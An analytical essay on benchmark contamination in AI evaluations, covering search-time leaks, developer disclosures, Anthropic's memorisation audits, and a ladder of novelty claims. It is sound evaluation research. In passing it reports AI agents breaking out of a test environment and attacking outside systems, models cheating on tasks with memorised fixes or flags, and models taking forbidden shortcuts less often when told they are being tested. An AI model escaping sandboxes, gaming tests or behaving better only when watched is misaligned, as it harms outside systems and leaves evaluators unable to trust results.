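Akhtar and colleagues take the result as a warning not to rely on secrecy alone, because they think developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed type of test, even if no item leaks. ARC-AGI is consistent with this view. But a private benchmark will also saturate if models master the skill it tests.

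The result is also weak evidence on whether public scores are too high, because the index depends mainly on how far apart the top models' scores are. If exposure raised all five scores by about the same amount, the gap would hardly change. A private test could therefore give more accurate scores than a public one and still stop separating the best models just as early.

### Answers found during the test

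A model with web access can look up an answer that was never in its training data. Han and colleagues call this search-time contamination. They gave three of Perplexity's search agents questions from HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA (a test of short factual questions) and checked which web pages the agents retrieved. The agents found a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA questions.

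The agents did better on the affected HLE questions than on the others, but the affected questions may have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the affected questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, an agent answered about 13 more of HLE's 2,500 questions correctly because of the copies. That raises its score by half a percentage point, which matters only when comparing models with nearly equal scores.

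The true effect is probably larger, because the researchers looked only for Hugging Face addresses. When they limited the search to pages older than each benchmark, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell again. Newer pages on other sites may therefore have contained answers, legitimate new information, or both. The date filter was imperfect because some pages lack dates. GPQA scores hardly changed in any of these conditions, probably because the agents could answer most of the questions without searching.

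Older tests are more exposed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). The agent retrieved a page containing the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam set.

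Wang and colleagues also report that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but the evidence for that figure is weak. It matches the difference between the agent's score of 24.8% on 149 HLE questions and its score of 20.8% on those where no suspicious link appeared in the search results. The agent retrieved an actual answer for only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers can account for at most 2 points. The rest could be due to chance or differences in difficulty.

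BrowseComp is harder to protect because it tests the ability to look things up on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that some of its models' correct answers had come from leaked material instead of the research the questions call for. It improved its detection of such cases, blocked the sources and reran the affected questions. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are in a revision of its system card, and those for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are in its system card. Both rows show results for several agents working together.

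| Model | Original score | Answers flagged | Still correct without the leak | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.81% | 11 | 8 | 86.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.62% | 11 | 5 | 82.07% |

The corrections are small, and 13 of the 22 flagged answers were still correct without the leak. For the single-agent scores, however, Anthropic marked newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions, which probably lowered those scores too far. The improved detection method caught cases that the first version had missed, but others may remain undetected.

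A high score on BrowseComp can also come from training. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions without tools. When researchers let it search but removed every document that supported an answer, it scored 8.0%. The model apparently stopped giving answers it could produce without tools when the search did not confirm them. As with Claude Mythos Preview, the score without tools may include memorised answers and ordinary knowledge.

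Benchmark owners cannot rule out these problems in advance, because whether a model finds an answer depends on which sites it can reach and what it does in a particular run. Testers therefore have to restrict access and read the logs every time. Switching off web access is not always enough, since a programming task may come with a version history that includes the fix, and a capable agent may break out of its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did so during a cybersecurity test and attacked outside systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the agents obtained an answer key, and that some of the transcripts had been altered, so the logs were not a reliable record.

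## What developers disclose and what a novelty claim needs

Only a model's developer can search everything the model trained on, so outsiders depend on what developers choose to report. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the flagship language models of 30 developers for information on train-test overlap, the extent to which a benchmark's test data appear in the training data. A model passed if its training data were public, or if its developer reported the overlap for the benchmarks it used and described how it measured it. A model also passed if its developer had removed test items before training, since this implies zero overlap.

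Nine models passed. Four had public training data (OLMo, Pythia, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2). For the other five (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Apple Intelligence and Writer's Palmyra), the developers had published an analysis or a filtering method. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because its report gave too little detail about the method. For the other 20, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and DeepSeek, the survey found no analysis.

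This standard was easy to meet because Zhang and colleagues did not judge how good each method was. GPT-4 met it, although OpenAI's check could miss an almost word-for-word copy one time in five. Yet the survey's leading example of an unfounded claim is GPT-4's result on Codeforces, which OpenAI had described as free of contamination. Zhang and colleagues argue that overlap statistics would have made the problem clear. Those statistics might have shown that the old problems were in the training data, but not how much this raised the score.

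Some of the most informative disclosures since then have been admissions of error, such as those about Soofi S, Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on contamination. The section covers the SWE-bench programming benchmarks, the chart-reading benchmark CharXiv, and MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images.

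The SWE-bench tasks come from public code repositories, and Anthropic still saw signs of memorisation after filtering its training data. In one case, the model derived, built and tested its own solution, then wrote exactly the same helper functions as the reference solution. To find such cases, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the reference and estimate the probability that it had been memorised. The Claude model looked for signs such as identical comments, or identical code where other approaches were possible, and was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also searched for long stretches of identical comments.

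Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious problems. It removed a problem if any attempt by any compared model exceeded the threshold, so all the models were scored on the same problems. A threshold of 1.0 keeps every problem. At Anthropic's reference threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column below subtracts those 3.5 points from the full lead.

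| Benchmark | Problems | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead on all problems | Lowest possible lead at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | 6.0 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | 20.9 points |

Anthropic repeated this across the full range of thresholds, and Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead throughout. The results became erratic only at the strictest thresholds, where fewer than about 30 problems remained.

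Anthropic calls it conservative to remove problems that any model may have memorised, but this can favour the stronger model. Suppose one model solves 94 of 100 problems and another solves 81. Removing ten problems that both solved leaves scores of 84 and 71 out of 90, so the lead grows from 13 to 14.4 percentage points.

Anthropic searched its pretraining data for distinctive answers from CharXiv and found most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs. They were there even though Anthropic had removed training images that matched test images by perceptual hash, a digital fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Anthropic then rewrote 100 items by hand so that the correct answer changed. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might ask about the second-lowest instead.

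According to *Section 6*, a published summary of that part of the system card, Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the original items and 85.1% on the rewritten ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also scored higher on the rewritten items. Anthropic concluded that contamination probably did not contribute meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score.

That is reasonable, but 100 items are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If the two versions are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so memorised answers could have added up to 8 points. The rewritten items may also be slightly easier, since all three models did better on them. Even 8 points would be only a third of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on the full benchmark, where they scored 86.1% and 61.5% without tools.

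Many MMMU-Pro images were also in the training data, mainly through textbooks and homework sites. Few of the questions could be rewritten at the same difficulty, and Anthropic thought that testing only those few would give a biased picture. Because it couldn't estimate the effect of the exposure, it left MMMU-Pro out of its results and explained why. Exposure alone had not led it to drop CharXiv.

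### Dupree's objection

K. M. Dupree objected to the SWE-bench analysis, arguing that an imperfect detector could show a steady lead even if memorisation explained the whole gain. The simulation code in *anthropic-error*, posted by kmdupr33, starts with 500 problems, of which the older model solves about 80%. Each problem gets a random memorisation score between 0.05 and 0.9. The newer model solves everything the older one did plus half of the rest, and the code raises the score of each newly solved problem by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.65, capped at 0.9. The newer model's whole advantage therefore comes from problems with raised scores, but many of those scores are still lower than the scores of other problems.

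Applying Anthropic's filter to these assumptions gives the following expected results:

| Threshold | Problems left | Older model | Newer model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 points |
| 0.8 | 419 | 84.2% | 89.5% | 5.3 points |
| 0.7 | 360 | 84.9% | 89.4% | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 245 | 86.5% | 89.2% | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 134 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 0.9 points |

The newer model stays ahead at every threshold, although its whole advantage comes from memorisation. Dupree is therefore right that keeping a lead at every threshold does not rule out memorisation. The table also resembles Anthropic's results. As Anthropic relaxed the filter, Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same while the older models' rates fell. Anthropic writes that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems.

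But the simulated lead is far from stable, since it falls by nearly half as soon as the filter removes 16% of the problems. Anthropic's filter removed a similar share, and the lead on SWE-bench Pro fell by at most a seventh. (The simulated lead would stay above 9 points at all these thresholds if each model were scored only on its own unflagged problems, but Anthropic scored every model on the same ones.)

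A detector worse than the simulated one could still produce Anthropic's results. Let g be the lead on all problems, c the share of the newer model's additional successes that the filter removes, and r the share of all problems that it removes. If the newer model also solves everything the older one does, then

lead after filtering = g × (1 − c) / (1 − r)

If the filter removes memorised successes at the same rate as other problems, c equals r and the lead does not change. For SWE-bench Pro, g is 24.4 points, the filtered lead is at least 20.9 points, and r is at most 0.15, so c is at most 0.27. If memorisation explained the whole lead, the auditor must have missed at least 73% of the memorised solutions. The same calculation gives at least 62% for SWE-bench Verified and at least 54% for Multilingual.

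Miss rates that high are possible because the auditor checks for copied wording, and a model that has memorized how a bug was fixed can write the fix differently. Anthropic describes 0.7 as a setting meant to catch most cases, but it does not report how many known cases the auditor catches. Anthropic could measure this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on some of the reference solutions, including reworded ones, and running the auditor on the results.

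There is also reason to suspect that memorisation contributed to the score on SWE-bench Verified. Mythos Preview solved about 470 of the 500 tasks in an average run, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's audit had found to be seriously flawed. Many of those tasks require details that are easier to remember than to guess.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that memorisation explains the whole improvement. Anthropic reports similar gains on internal coding benchmarks that were not in any training data. This comparison is the most relevant because it tests the same skill and doesn't depend on the auditor. But the contamination section doesn't name these benchmarks or give scores, so readers cannot judge how similar the gains were. The CharXiv rewrite doesn't depend on the auditor either, but it tests chart reading. A comparable rewrite of SWE-bench tasks would answer Dupree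 more directly.

Mythos Preview also scored 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, held after its training cut-off, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Two of the three judges were Anthropic models, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault with 58 of the 60 solutions. This is strong evidence of a large improvement on new problems, though only in mathematics. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public results, estimates that the model was a month or two ahead of the competition on many high-quality benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. The larger lead there could reflect strength in programming, some memorisation, or both.

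Anthropic writes that memorisation "is not a primary explanation" for the improvement, and later that memorisation "does not explain" it. The evidence supports the first wording better, because the analysis does not rule out a partial effect.

### Later system cards

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, its next model of this class, had scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. For its memorisation screening, it referred readers to the system card for Mythos Preview instead of publishing a new analysis. But that screening covered Mythos Preview's solutions, not those of Mythos 5, and the newer model may have seen more copies of the tasks.

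An outside test suggests that a new screening would have been worthwhile. The security company Endor Labs gave Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, 200 security-related coding tasks and confirmed cheating on 38 of them. Nearly all of the 38 involved fixes that the model had memorised from the original projects. Fable 5 also solved four tasks that no earlier combination of model and agent had solved, and Endor Labs' checks suggested these solutions were genuine. The 19% cheating rate can't be compared with the 8% to 15% of problems that Anthropic's filter removed, because the tasks and criteria differ.

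By September, Anthropic had changed which benchmarks it reported. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on contamination, and it omits SWE-bench Verified, CharXiv, GPQA Diamond and BrowseComp. It adds newer tests, such as DeepSWE, whose tasks were written from scratch to avoid contamination. Replacing old benchmarks is a sensible response to exposure, but it does not help with those that remain. Anthropic still reported 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro without mentioning memorisation, although its April analysis had found signs of memorisation on that benchmark.

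Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful change in how Anthropic described the training.

### Why safety tests need the same check

Developers also use test results to decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's compliance framework for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier AI covers how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. A risk assessment that relies on tests that were in the training data can overstate or understate the risk.

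A model can look more capable than it is on tests of dangerous abilities if it has memorised the answers. In capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of hacking skill, the model must break into a system and find a secret string called the flag. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by the research group Transluce that Claude 3.5 "solved" some broken exercises by reciting memorised flags. This is unusually clear evidence of memorisation because nobody could have solved those exercises honestly, but it does not show how many working exercises the model solved the same way. As a simple check, testers could include a few exercises from public collections, disable the route to the flag, and count the correct answers.

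Tests of behaviour have the opposite problem, because exposure can make a model look safer. Suppose a test has 1,000 situations in which a model might deceive a user, and 600 of them were in its safety training. If the model misbehaves in 1% of the familiar situations and 10% of the others, its measured rate is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

which is less than half the rate in new situations. Safety training often uses practice situations that resemble the tests, so this can happen even if no test item leaked. Anthropic evidently recognises the risk. In a risk report, Anthropic includes a section on contamination and "Goodharting", which means training toward a measure until it no longer reflects what it was meant to measure.

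A model that has read about a safety test may also recognise it and behave better than usual. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how much recognition can matter. In its experiment, models faced a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

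This was a quick test of one environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative. The model was also told about the benchmark, so the test does not show that Fable 5.2 recognised anything from its training data. But if a model did recognise a published safety test, the result could understate its misbehaviour by a similar factor.

Anthropic already measures how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal signals suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, these figures do not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Newly written situations would help separate recognition of a particular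 test from a general suspicion of being tested, because a model cannot recognize a situation it has never seen.

### A ladder of novelty claims

The claim "the model had never seen these problems" can be anything from an assumption to a near-certainty. The table lists novelty claims from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
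| Not knowingly trained on | The developer checked with the teams responsible for pretraining, post-training and purchased data | "We did not deliberately include this benchmark in training." |
| Removed by a stated filter | The matching rule and the stages of training it covered | "Before training, we removed documents that shared 13 consecutive words with a test item." |
| No match found by a stated search | The data searched, the method, and the share of planted copies that it found | "We searched all training data for exact and reworded copies and found none. The search found 90% of the reworded copies we had planted." |
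| First published after the training cut-off | The date of the earliest known copy, and a cut-off that covers every stage of training | "The items first appeared publicly after the latest date in our training data." |
| Written after the weights were fixed | A record of when the items were written, and proof that the model has not changed since | "The model cannot have trained on these items." |

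If the developer has released the weights (the model's internal numbers) for download, anyone can check that the weights have not changed. Otherwise, before the test is written, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that would change if any of the weights did.

A developer can check how well a search of the training data works by planting reworded and translated test items in a copy of that data and measuring the share the search finds. This share matters because finding no match is weak evidence that a task was new if the search misses most copies.

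Even the strongest claim in the table is about whether the items were new to the model, not whether the skills they require were. Claiming that a problem needs a new idea requires further evidence, such as the statements First Proof contributors made in advance. All these claims also require a record of what the model could look up during the test.

A result in Anthropic's September system card shows how the ladder works. The MathArena team builds the ArXivMath benchmark every month from the abstracts of new math research papers. Mythos 5.1 averaged 91.3% on the 49 problems from June 2026 without tools, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.7%.

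The model's training cut-off was also June 2026. Anthropic writes that the training data may include some of the abstracts and that it has not checked. The result therefore supports only the lowest claim, that Anthropic did not knowingly train on the problems. Describing them as "problems from June 2026, tested in a system card from September" might wrongly suggest that they are newer than the training data.

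The uncertainty matters more for the ranking than for the score. Mythos 5.1's lead of 4.6 points amounts to just over two problems. An abstract normally states the paper's main result, so a model trained on it may well have read the answer. Three leaked abstracts could therefore account for the whole lead. Without its successes on those three problems, the model's score would fall from above 90% to about 85%.

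Anthropic could make a stronger claim with little effort by searching its training data for the 49 abstracts and reporting the score on those without a match. A set of problems from July would support the claim that the problems first appeared after the cut-off, as long as no earlier drafts of the papers had circulated.

Mythos Preview's olympiad result already supports that claim, because the contest took place on 21 and 22 March 2026, after the cut-off. Anthropic was using an early version of the model internally by 24 February, but it tested the final version and doesn't say when it finished training that version. If training ended before the contest, publishing the date would show that the model could have seen the problems only if they had leaked in advance. Even then, the result could not meet the strictest description in the table, because organisers write the problems well before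 the exam.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who report results on a public benchmark should also publish overlap statistics or their training data. Developers choose which results to publish, and only they can search their training data. Zhang and colleagues would let each developer choose how to measure overlap, and they compare reporting it to the expectation that scientists report confidence intervals.

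The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a reader can often recalculate a confidence interval from the published results, but nobody outside the company can check an overlap figure for private data. A developer could also choose a method that finds very little overlap. Letting developers choose the method therefore works only if they describe it precisely and report how many known copies it finds.

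The opposing view is that whoever alleges contamination should have to show it. No search can prove that a corpus of trillions of tokens contains no reworded copy of a question, so a critic can always suggest that the search missed one. Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep some data private, including contracts and user privacy. On this view, benchmark authors and independent testers should do more by writing new tests and keeping some of them secret. Zhang and colleagues accept that these methods are valuable but point out that new tests are expensive, soon become outdated, and make it hard to compare models over several years.

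The more persuasive view is that the burden of proof depends on what the developer claims. A developer that says its model solved unfamiliar problems should support that statement, because it is a claim about the training data. If a developer reports only a benchmark score, it need not prove that the items were new, but readers should not treat the score as evidence of generalisation. Nor should they treat a developer's silence as evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated, because this would reward developers for not checking. For example, Anthropic's caveat about ArXivMath invites doubts that a competitor could avoid by saying nothing.

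Critics who claim that memorisation explains a result also need evidence beyond proof that the model was exposed to the task. A large drop in score on rewritten items of equal difficulty would count, as would answers containing details that the model could not have worked out. Dupree's simulation shows that Anthropic's filter could not by itself establish that the gain was genuine, but it provides no evidence that the gain came from memory.
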